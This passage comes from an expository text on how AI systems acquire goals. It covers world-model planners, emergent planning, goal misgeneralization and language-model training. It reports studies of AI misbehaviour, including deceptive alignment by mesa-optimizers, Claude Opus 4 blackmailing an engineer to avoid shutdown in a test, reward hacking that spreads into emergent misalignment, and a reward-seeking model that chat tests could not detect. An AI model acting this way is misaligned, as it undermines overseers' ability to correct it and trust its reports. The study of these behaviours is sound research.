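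The goal arrives after training, as a photograph of the finished job. The encoder converts the photograph into features *z<sub>g</sub>*, and the planner looks for the movements *a* that minimize

$$\mathcal{E}(a) = \lVert \hat z(a) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where *ẑ*(*a*) stands for the features that the predictor expects after those movements. The bars mean that the planner adds up the sizes of the differences between the predicted features and those of the photograph. It searches much as PlaNet does, but PlaNet's evaluator is a learned reward model, while V-JEPA 2's evaluator is a subtraction. A user can change its goal by supplying another photograph, without retraining anything.

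Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data and ran each task ten times in each one. They compared it with Octo, which also receives a goal image but learned by imitation to map images directly to movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Reach a position while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
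| Reach a position while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For picking up and placing objects, the researchers supplied instrumental goals as well as the terminal one. Besides the final photograph, they gave the robot one of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination, and the robot pursued each for a fixed number of steps. The success rates depended on these extra photographs. With only the final one, a planner that looks one movement ahead might send the arm to the destination without the object, since this would make the scene look more like the photograph.

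In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled up this approach by training predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. They gave each model a single goal image. Larger models succeeded more often on a real robot arm. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters solved object-handling tasks that required looking further ahead. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying. All the models scored outcomes by their distance from the goal image, so the improvement came from better prediction while the goal stayed the same.

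The choice of distance measure still matters, because a goal photograph includes details the user may not care about. Suppose someone photographs a cup on a shelf while a lamp is on, and later gives a robot that photograph as its goal when the lamp is off. If the robot could reach the switch, turning on the lamp might reduce the distance to the photograph more than moving the cup would.

*Slot-JEPA* (2026) provides evidence that a poor measure of distance to the goal can limit a planner. Its model represents scenes in terms of objects and succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm trials, compared with 35.2% for an updated version of V-JEPA 2. Replacing the V-JEPA 2 system's predictor while keeping its distance measure raised its success rate to 58.3%, so prediction explained part of the difference. But that distance measure gave weak guidance when the arm was far from the goal. It tracked the arm's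 distance from the goal less closely than Slot-JEPA's measure did, even when the researchers computed it from real images instead of predicted ones, so perfect predictions wouldn't have fixed the problem.

### What to seek before there is a task

Human operators had already moved the arm around, so V-JEPA 2 didn't have to choose what to explore. The operators' aims presumably shaped the data, even though nobody labelled those aims. A system that collects its own data has to choose actions before it has a task, so it needs a way to score them that doesn't depend on one.

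The standard early example is Plan2Explore, from Sekar and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*. Alongside its world model, it trains an *ensemble*, a group of small networks that each predict what will happen next. The planner looks for actions on which these predictions disagree:

$$r_{\text{int}}(s,a) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[f_k(s,a)\big]$$

Here *f<sub>k</sub>* is the prediction of network *k*. If five networks predict that a ball will stop at positions 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the variance is 0 and the system has no reason to push the ball. If they predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the variance is 2 and pushing it looks worthwhile. After the system has explored, researchers give it a reward function for a task, and it learns to earn that reward by practising inside its world model. Sekar and colleagues tried this on 20 control tasks with camera images, and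 reported the best results up to then for agents that had explored without task rewards.

The definition of curiosity affects what an agent seeks. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. An agent rewarded for prediction errors could watch it forever, since its best guess of 0.5 is always wrong by 0.5. Plan2Explore instead rewards disagreement among an ensemble of networks. With enough data, every network would predict 0.5, so the agent would get no reward for watching.

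Researchers call such objectives *intrinsic motivation*, rewards that don't depend on an outside task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) reviews several kinds. Some reward uncertainty in the world model, and others reward how much the model changes when it gets new data. *Empowerment* rewards an agent for being where its actions can reliably produce many different outcomes, so the agent would prefer being in the middle of a room to being locked in a cupboard.

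Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 of these objectives in one system. Each objective determined what the agent explored, and the world model learned from that experience. Task rewards trained separate parts of the system, without changing the world model or the exploration. Across 25 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, many objectives led to performance as good as an agent trained on the task reward achieved. In Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools, the best objective led to 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the task reward. Many objectives that didn't use prediction errors or uncertainty did no better than random exploration in Craftax.

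Keller and colleagues prevented the objectives from changing the world model's learning rule, so the objectives could affect the model only through the experience they led the agent to collect. The resulting models still differed in usefulness. This supports the reader who told Millidge that a world model isn't neutral, because an agent that never seeks out some part of the world will have a poor model of it. Learning a world model without a task also doesn't mean learning it without preferences. The researchers gave these agents their first preference, for novelty or something similar, and the agents pursued it for its own sake, while the researchers used it as a means to a better model.

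### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The same reward can teach a system both how to plan and what to plan for. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) gave a reinforcement learner a learned world model but no procedure for using it. Before each real move, the learner could usually make 19 imaginary moves, choosing which to try and when to start again from the current position. They tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can ruin a level. The learner solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model. It was rewarded only for real moves, and it became good at planning because planning helped it choose moves that were rewarded.

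*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that played Sokoban without a separate planner or world model. The network carries information from one step to the next and does several rounds of computation before each move. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks of this design play better with extra time to compute, which suggested that they might be planning.

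Bush and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would enter it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would next leave the square and in which direction. The probes did far better when given the network's activity than when given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

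These routes changed as the network computed. Some grew forward from boxes and others backward from targets. In one example, the network dropped a short route that was blocked and formed a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate.

They then built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the network's plans. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares along the short route, and a pattern for the direction that would begin the long route. When made in the network's last layer, these edits led the player to take the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. Edits to a box's route worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. Editing the plans changed what the player did, so the plans weren't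 just a by-product of the network's activity.

The edits changed the route but not the goal. An edit counted as a success only if the player still solved the level by getting every box onto a target. Bush and colleagues didn't find, or look for, a separate component that scores outcomes. The board shows where the targets are, and the network builds some plans backward from them, so part of the goal may lie in how the network treats a target square. Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a similar Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that the activity representing a route also behaves like an estimate of the route's value, and when two routes compete, the stronger activity tends to survive. This network's evaluator is therefore not a single part that could be removed and replaced.

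This evidence comes from a small world and a network design that its inventors chose because it might help with planning. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in another game and in a different kind of network, but leave open whether learners in general come to plan.

### Mesa-optimization

Training searches for network weights that score well on an objective, such as reward. The resulting network may itself search for actions or plans that score well on an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for such a network and *mesa-objective* for the objective it uses. The mesa-objective can differ from the training objective, as human goals differ from what evolution selects for, an example the paper gives.

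Their definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly. MuZero's tree search doesn't make it qualify, because programmers wrote the search. The Sokoban network is a closer match, since training produced something like a search, but it isn't clear that the network contains an explicit objective. It might contain only heuristics for extending and discarding routes, which together move boxes to targets.

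A mesa-optimizer could behave well in training and still have a different objective. If it also understood that training would change its objective, it might have a reason to behave as its trainers wanted until training ended. Everitt and colleagues' TI-considering agent reasons this way when it avoids the user who would correct it. Nothing in the Sokoban studies suggests that the network represents its own training, so they offer no evidence about this possibility.

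### Coins, corners and colours

Goal misgeneralization doesn't require any internal search, so researchers can show it from behaviour alone. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right in all of the roughly 100,000 training levels. When the researchers moved it, the agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

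During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward. Placing the coin randomly in just a few per cent of training levels made the failure much less common. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening them. After training where keys were scarce, they collected more than they could use when keys were plentiful, as if keys had become worth having for their own sake. Carbonell's remark about income becoming a goal in itself describes the same pattern in people.

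Later work shows that the goal an agent learns can be arbitrary. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem, which suggested that it preferred colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and other chance details of training, could change what the agent preferred.

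The content of this goal comes partly from chance. The reward ruled out many goals, but it couldn't distinguish among those that fitted the training levels equally well. Byrnes and Turner both expect something like this in people, whose goals could depend on the order of early experiences as the goal here depends on the random seed.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a training method that would rule out more wrong goals. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, which is hardly affected by a rare level in which "go right" fails. Their method instead minimizes the agent's largest *regret*, the gap between the reward it gets in a level and the most it could have got there. If an agent gets 0 out of a possible 1 in one level in a thousand, its average reward falls by only 0.001, but its largest regret is 1. They proved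 that goal misgeneralization, as they formally define it, can't occur if training fully achieves this aim. Existing methods that approximate it did better than ordinary training in their grid worlds, but still sometimes failed. The method also needs levels in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, so the designer has to foresee that such levels might matter.

### Editing what a maze-solver seeks

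In another of the 2022 experiments, neural networks learned to steer a simulated mouse to cheese in mazes. Turner, Ulisse Mini and others examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). It had trained only on mazes with the cheese in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes with cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

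The researchers found eleven channels, or sets of matching activations across the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. When they raised the activation at a chosen location in one of these channels, the mouse often headed there, even though there was no cheese at that location. They also recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving, the mouse tended to ignore the cheese. Neither method used new rewards or retraining.

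Unlike the Sokoban edits, these edits changed the destination, but they gave only partial control. Several channels carried overlapping information about the cheese, and the mouse was still attracted to the corner. It was also harder to draw the mouse to squares far from its usual route to the top right.

Turner's group concluded that the network had several goals whose influence depended on context, which fits shard theory. The mouse's behavior supports this reading over one in which the network gives each outcome a single fixed score. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. Straight-line distance shouldn't affect a planner that compares routes, because the mouse can't walk through walls. But the same result raises doubt about whether the network plans at all, since it may just move the mouse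 toward cheese that is nearby in the image. If so, the experiment shows that researchers can find and move a learned goal inside a network, but not that they could do the same in a planner, which they would need to do to use such edits as a design method.

### The cost of keeping goals separate

Unlike V-JEPA 2, the Sokoban network apparently has no separate place for its goal. In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Millidge gives a reason to expect such systems. In a fully separated system, someone could replace the world model, the planner or the reward function and keep the other parts. Millidge argues that this flexibility takes a lot of computation, so training and engineering both tend to produce systems with less of it.

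A planner that can pursue different goals needs more computation when it acts, because it has to work out a plan for each one. Many trained systems reduce this computation by storing the results of planning in a policy or a value function, but what they have stored may be useless for a different goal. Planning for different goals also requires learning more about the world, whereas MuZero's world model can leave out whatever has no bearing on winning.

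The robot experiments give an idea of how long planning takes. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds to choose each movement because it compared 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. When Assran and colleagues planned with Cosmos, a large video-generation model, each movement took four minutes with only a tenth as many candidates. Octo, which doesn't search, did worse than V-JEPA 2 on every task except simple reaching. But Octo and V-JEPA 2 differ in too many other ways for this to be a fair test of Millidge's argument.

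*Orthogonality is expensive* takes its title from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which the essay does not dispute. In the forum version, Millidge specifies that he means a single system that can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. A machine that could only ever make paperclips would fit Bostrom's thesis but wouldn't have this flexibility.

Millidge describes a trade-off, and where a system falls on it depends on how many goals its owners want it to serve. A factory arm that does one job gains little from a general world model, while a household robot that gets a new request every hour gains much more. RoboJEPA suggests that developers are willing to accept the drawbacks of a general world model for that benefit. Still, Millidge's argument is a good reason not to assume that a trained system contains an evaluator that someone can replace.

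### Whether a world model could contain its own planner

The Sokoban network started with no planner, and training produced one. A world model trained to predict might likewise come to contain a planner whose goals differ from those of the evaluator outside it.

If programmers have deliberately built a world model, a planner and an evaluator, Byrnes thinks a separate planning agent is unlikely to arise inside the world model. They would design the world model's learning algorithm to search effectively among plausible models of the world. It wouldn't search well through the much wider range of programs that includes self-contained planning agents. This would also be a very inefficient way to produce a planner, because the hidden agent would need its own methods for learning values and imagining plans, when the programmers have already supplied both. He adds that the problem would be easy to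 deal with if it did happen. He worries much more that the system will work as designed and carry out a disastrous plan that its evaluator scores highly.

The Sokoban network isn't a direct counterexample to Byrnes's argument. Its training rewarded good moves, and no other part of the system could plan, so training favored planning inside the network. A world model trained only to predict isn't rewarded for good moves. But Byrnes's argument depends on keeping the two kinds of training separate, and some designs combine them. MuZero trains its world model to support predictions of value and policy, so training also favors a model that helps the system choose good moves.

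A reader suggested to Byrnes a less exotic way that a system could come to pursue goals represented as beliefs in its world model. As the system becomes more capable, its world model may form beliefs about what the system's goals are and estimate how well each plan would serve them. If these estimates are usually better than those of the simpler value function, the value function could learn to copy them.

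Byrnes answered that believing something is your goal doesn't make it attractive. He could define "my utility" as the fraction of shirts on Earth with an odd number of buttons, but he would feel no urge to increase it, because nothing has connected it with reward. The value function also keeps learning. A woman who loves jazz may put some on while depressed, find that she doesn't enjoy it, and learn not to play it when she feels that way. A goal that stopped leading to reward would lose its appeal in the same way. The reader accepted this as an answer to one version of the worry, that a person trained to enjoy productive thinking could pursue almost any goal because the thinking would keep feeling good.

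This reply is strong for a brain, which keeps receiving innate rewards throughout life, but weaker for an artificial system whose developers stop updating the value function after training. If that function had already learned to assign value based on how the world model represents the system's goals, no later reward would correct it. Even in a system that keeps learning, the correction comes only after an expected reward fails to arrive, which could be too late to stop a plan that takes years.

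## Language models and goals learned from text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. They can plan a week in Rome or write software for hours, usually without a separate component that scores outcomes as they go. PlaNet has a reward model and V-JEPA 2 has a goal photograph, but a language model has only its weights and its input text.

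Language models are the hardest case for the claim that a planner needs a separate evaluator. Their goals could come from the human text they learned to predict, from fine-tuning on a character that developers describe, from reinforcement learning, or from the instruction in the prompt.

### Prediction turned into action

In *pretraining*, developers adjust the network until it predicts text well. From sentences like "She threw the drowning man a rope", it learns to predict "rope" after the words before it. When it writes, it produces "rope" because it predicts that word. It uses *P* to choose its words, and no *U* appears in the calculation.

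Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* calls pretraining a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, and argues that nothing like it happens in people. When someone listens to a friend, her brain predicts sounds, and when she speaks, it sends commands to her mouth and throat. There is no simple way to convert those predictions into commands. A pretrained model needs no motive to copy what it has read. People also imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward. For example, a boy may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, or be put off if someone he despises does.

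Byrnes accepts that a language model that learns human-like behaviour also picks up human-like desires. A language model therefore isn't a counterexample to his theory of the brain, but it shows that a system can produce sensible plans without an evaluator of its own. The people who wrote its training text had already done much of the evaluating. For example, when a model writes that someone throws a rope to a drowning man, the rope is there because people generally want drowning men to live. The resulting goal is located inside the planner, since the same weights predict the text and choose the plan. It comes from outside, because other people's wants shaped the text, and it is mostly controlled from outside, because writing a sentence doesn't change the weights.

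Byrnes attributes 99% of current models' competent behaviour to imitation, and illustrates this with guesses about how likely a model is to produce a difficult proof. An untrained network might produce it with probability 10<sup>−50</sup>. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, training on human or AI ratings to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability increases, or 95%.

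That is still a large share, but it measures competence, and instilling goals may take much less training. Suppose a pretrained model is equally likely to continue a conversation as a nurse or as a poisoner. Training it to always continue as the nurse only doubles the probability of that role, but it determines which of two opposite goals the model pursues. Later training could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still determine most of its goals.

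### Changing what the text says about AI

Pretraining text includes novels about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. A model that has learned to predict such behavior from AIs might behave that way itself when its prompt identifies it as an AI. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. One model learned from ordinary data, and another from data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from data that included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced dilemmas. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two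 possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

The last column makes it unlikely that the models had just memorised answers. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, perhaps because the filtered training data contained hardly any text about an AI in such a situation.

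Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. The model trained on extra accounts of bad conduct now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to target in later training. If so, a model can learn a concept from text without the text determining whether the model pursues or avoids it.

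These were small models answering questions with two options, and their later training didn't include the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve reasoning. OpenAI researchers followed up the hypothesis in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads selected documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, summarise the result as largely negative. They report that the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and that the models showed no clear improvement in realistic conversations and tasks.

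Starting value-related training earlier may help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that received this training from the first token. After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. All the models' scores on tests of values fell, but those that had started earliest stayed ahead. They were no better than the others at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. The success rate of one kind of jailbreak rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

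### Fine-tuning on a described character

A pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone, so developers fine-tune it on examples of one character, usually a helpful assistant. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares training to a market in which traders bet on the next word. By the end of pretraining, traders who bet on nonsense have lost their money. Those who have become rich include some who expect a cheerful "Of course!" and some who expect a sulky refusal. Fine-tuning on a few helpful examples then moves money from the second group to the first.

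The choice may not carry over to situations that the examples leave out. In a fictional test scenario, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or had failed to suppress behaviour that came from pretraining. Its *Teaching Claude why* concludes that the second explanation was largely correct. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools to carry out a task. When the company ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour in this kind of test fell only slightly and then levelled off.

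Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored 0% on the blackmail test. Anthropic found that teaching a model why an action is right worked much better than only showing it the right action. In the fuller report, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) also found that training on documents about Claude's constitution, a written description of its intended character, improved behaviour in situations outside the training data. The improvement could last through later reinforcement learning.

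Descriptions can also change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a *model spec*, which sets out how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could learn different values if their documents described different specs. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with more than one goal, as CoinRun's training levels were, and the documents determined which one the models learned.

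Baines and colleagues tested how firmly such documents fix a goal. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading ships' crews to voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter, under which a qualified crew with fewer voyages that year goes first. Others read about clerks who seek profit by choosing the cheapest crew. All the models then saw 8,192 examples in which both rules picked the same crew. When the rules later conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters usually followed the one it had read about, 90% of the time for the charter and 92% of the time for the cheapest crew.

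The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The other 98% of the examples gave no information about which rule to follow, so all the informative ones favoured the opposite rule. That could reasonably be taken as a sign that the documents were out of date, which may explain why the drops were so large even though both models had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents.

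More worryingly, conversation didn't reveal the change. The retrained charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Baines and colleagues compare it to a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained to seek reward. That version took destructive actions to get reward, but chat tests couldn't distinguish it from a normal model.

Descriptions also had less effect on behaviour that nobody had demonstrated. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Documents about the charter raised the large model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%, but much of this gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the documents' stories of clerks applying the clauses with general descriptions. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in one invented world.

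When a language model takes its goal from a described character, the goal is located inside the model but comes from outside it, because developers choose the character. Control over the goal is also largely outside the model, and the ship experiment shows how easily someone else can change the goal.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning trains language models with a separate evaluator. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a network trained on people's ratings scores the model's answers. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, a program checks the result, for example by running the model's code. Developers generally deploy the trained model without the evaluator. The trained model then resembles a brain that keeps what it learned from its Steering Subsystem but no longer receives signals from it.

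Byrnes thinks human feedback and verifiable rewards have had different effects. Human feedback rewards answers that seem nice, whether the kindness behind them would last or would end as soon as betrayal became advantageous, so it increases both kinds in proportion. Since kindness in human writing usually isn't the first step of a plot, the lasting kind stays more common. Verifiable rewards reinforce whatever succeeds, and he expects them to increase ruthlessness at the expense of both kindness and incoherence. His evidence is a general argument, along with reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. He acknowledges that some early training tasks had bugs that rewarded cheating, and that developers can fix these bugs.

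A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic supports part of this worry. A model that learned to exploit flaws in its reward during coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, which the reward had not directly encouraged. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for the broader pattern in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general.

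Reward alone doesn't easily explain the spread, because nobody rewarded the other misbehaviour. Training on human text could explain it, since a character who cheats on one page is more likely to lie on the next. This fits work on *inoculation prompting*, cited by Tice and colleagues, in which unwanted behaviour is less likely to spread to other situations if the training prompt explicitly asks for it. The model may then associate cheating with following instructions rather than with being a cheater. This is close to shard theory, in which the effect of a reward depends on what the learner was thinking when the reward arrived. It also suggests that pretraining still shapes what a model learns from rewards.

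Rewards can spread good behaviour too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside its training, and kept the gains under adversarial pressure. So more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model more ruthless. But they rewarded good conduct directly, while Byrnes is mainly worried about rewards for success at hard tasks.

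None of these studies shows whether a model seeks reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using synthetic documents to give copies of a model contrasting beliefs. For example, researchers could lead one copy to believe that graders reward short answers and another that they reward long ones, then ask both a question for which neither length is better. If each copy wrote an answer of the length it believed graders rewarded, its beliefs about reward would be guiding its behaviour. If both wrote answers of similar length, they would probably be acting on something that past rewards had reinforced.

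Goals that come from reinforcement learning are located inside the model, but they originate outside it, in the reward and in the earlier training that the reward acted on. They are also controlled from outside, unless the model can predict how training will change it and alters its behaviour to prevent that change.

### The instruction in the prompt

For most users, the model's goal is whatever they type. "Find the cheapest flight to Oslo" gives it the goal of finding a low fare until the next message, much as a sentence from an experimenter made an image worth working for. A purely pretrained model might instead follow the flight request with another travel request, because lists of requests also occur on the internet. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make the model tend to carry out instructions, which is why a user's instruction can set its goal.

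A goal given in a user's message comes from outside the model and sits outside its weights, though the model processes it along with everything else it reads. The model has partial control over the goal. It can't delete the message, but during a long task it writes notes and sub-tasks that later steps treat as instructions. If an early note changes "cheapest flight" to "cheapest direct flight", the rest of the work may serve the wrong goal.

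### Do language models have utilities?

Instructions don't cover everything, so researchers have asked what language models prefer when nobody has given them a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They had 23 models choose between many pairs, in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

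$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

Larger models made more coherent choices. One test measured how often preferences formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices, and simple probes could read the utilities from the networks' internal activity.

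In 20 short scenarios, larger models also tended to value a starting situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending, which suggests that they valued it partly as a means to that ending. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

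No developer would want some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that they resist change. The preferences of different companies' models became more alike as the models grew, and the researchers suspect this is due to shared pretraining data. But companies also fine-tune their models in similar ways, so comparing each model before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

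A model that chooses coherently may still not work for what it chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the measurement on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other AI models judged the work without seeing the promise.

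| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging to do well or no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance across 8,400 comparisons. The second shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect it. A model might have doubted that the sponsor would pay, but the harmful causes made the work worse, so the promised consequences sometimes mattered. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, which the researchers had chosen. It seems that an aversion reinforced in training can affect a model's work, while a ranking inferred from its choices may not.

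This is good evidence against reading the fitted utilities as terminal goals, though it covers only the quality of short pieces of writing. Someone may sincerely prefer saving whales to saving wolves and still write an equally good essay for either. A stronger test would be to give a model a long task that it could finish in several ways and check whether it chose the one that led to the outcome it had ranked higher.

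The coherence of a model's answers also depends on the question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge other people's preferences in amounts of money. If a woman would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, $10 should make up for swapping the lamp for the vase. The models' answers often failed checks of this kind, and no single utility function could reproduce them. Predicting someone else's preferences differs from stating one's own, but the result is a reason not to assume that orderly choices come from one stored scale of value.

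### Whether text values will last

Byrnes expects imitation to matter less in future. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI has only two ways to find actions that achieve something difficult. It can imitate people who could do it, or it can search for actions that bring about what it wants, which he calls *consequentialism*. He thinks consequentialism produces ruthlessness unless someone deliberately prevents it.

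He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans started with no science and invented it. For the models to do the same, they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would build up, so the selection would have to depend on what works. Over the centuries, the influence of the original training text would fade until the selection process determined everything.

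A reader replied that people also rely on consequentialism to invent things, but that social instincts keep most people from being ruthless. A model that has copied something like those instincts from human writing might carry them into whatever it learns next. Byrnes answered that models can imitate Joe today and Joe after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process that changes him, at least not well enough to apply it to a new subject. This argument applies to current models. A later model that did learn that process from people could also learn their scruples.

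The other side also denies that people are so different from language models. Millidge thinks people learn most of their values by predicting their culture. Another reader suggested to Byrnes that children might absorb kindness without any reward for it, the same way they learn that hidden objects still exist. Byrnes replied that people in every culture know they could be unkind, so they choose kindness based on what they want. That seems right, but it doesn't show where that want came from. The reader granted that motives ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem, but maintained that early imitation might shape the social drives a person ends up with.

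Results from language models could settle whether values learned from text last, though not how children learn, because a child's brain doesn't turn predicted sounds directly into speech. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents that favour different values, then give both the same reinforcement learning on tasks where either value earns the same reward. The reward has to be neutral because everyone expects rewarding ruthlessness to teach some ruthlessness. Researchers would increase the amount of training in large steps and test the copies on long, unfamiliar tasks where the values conflict and acting on one requires giving something up. If the copies became alike as training increased, Byrnes would be right that the influence of text fades. If they stayed different even when using strategies that people had never written about, his opponents would be right.

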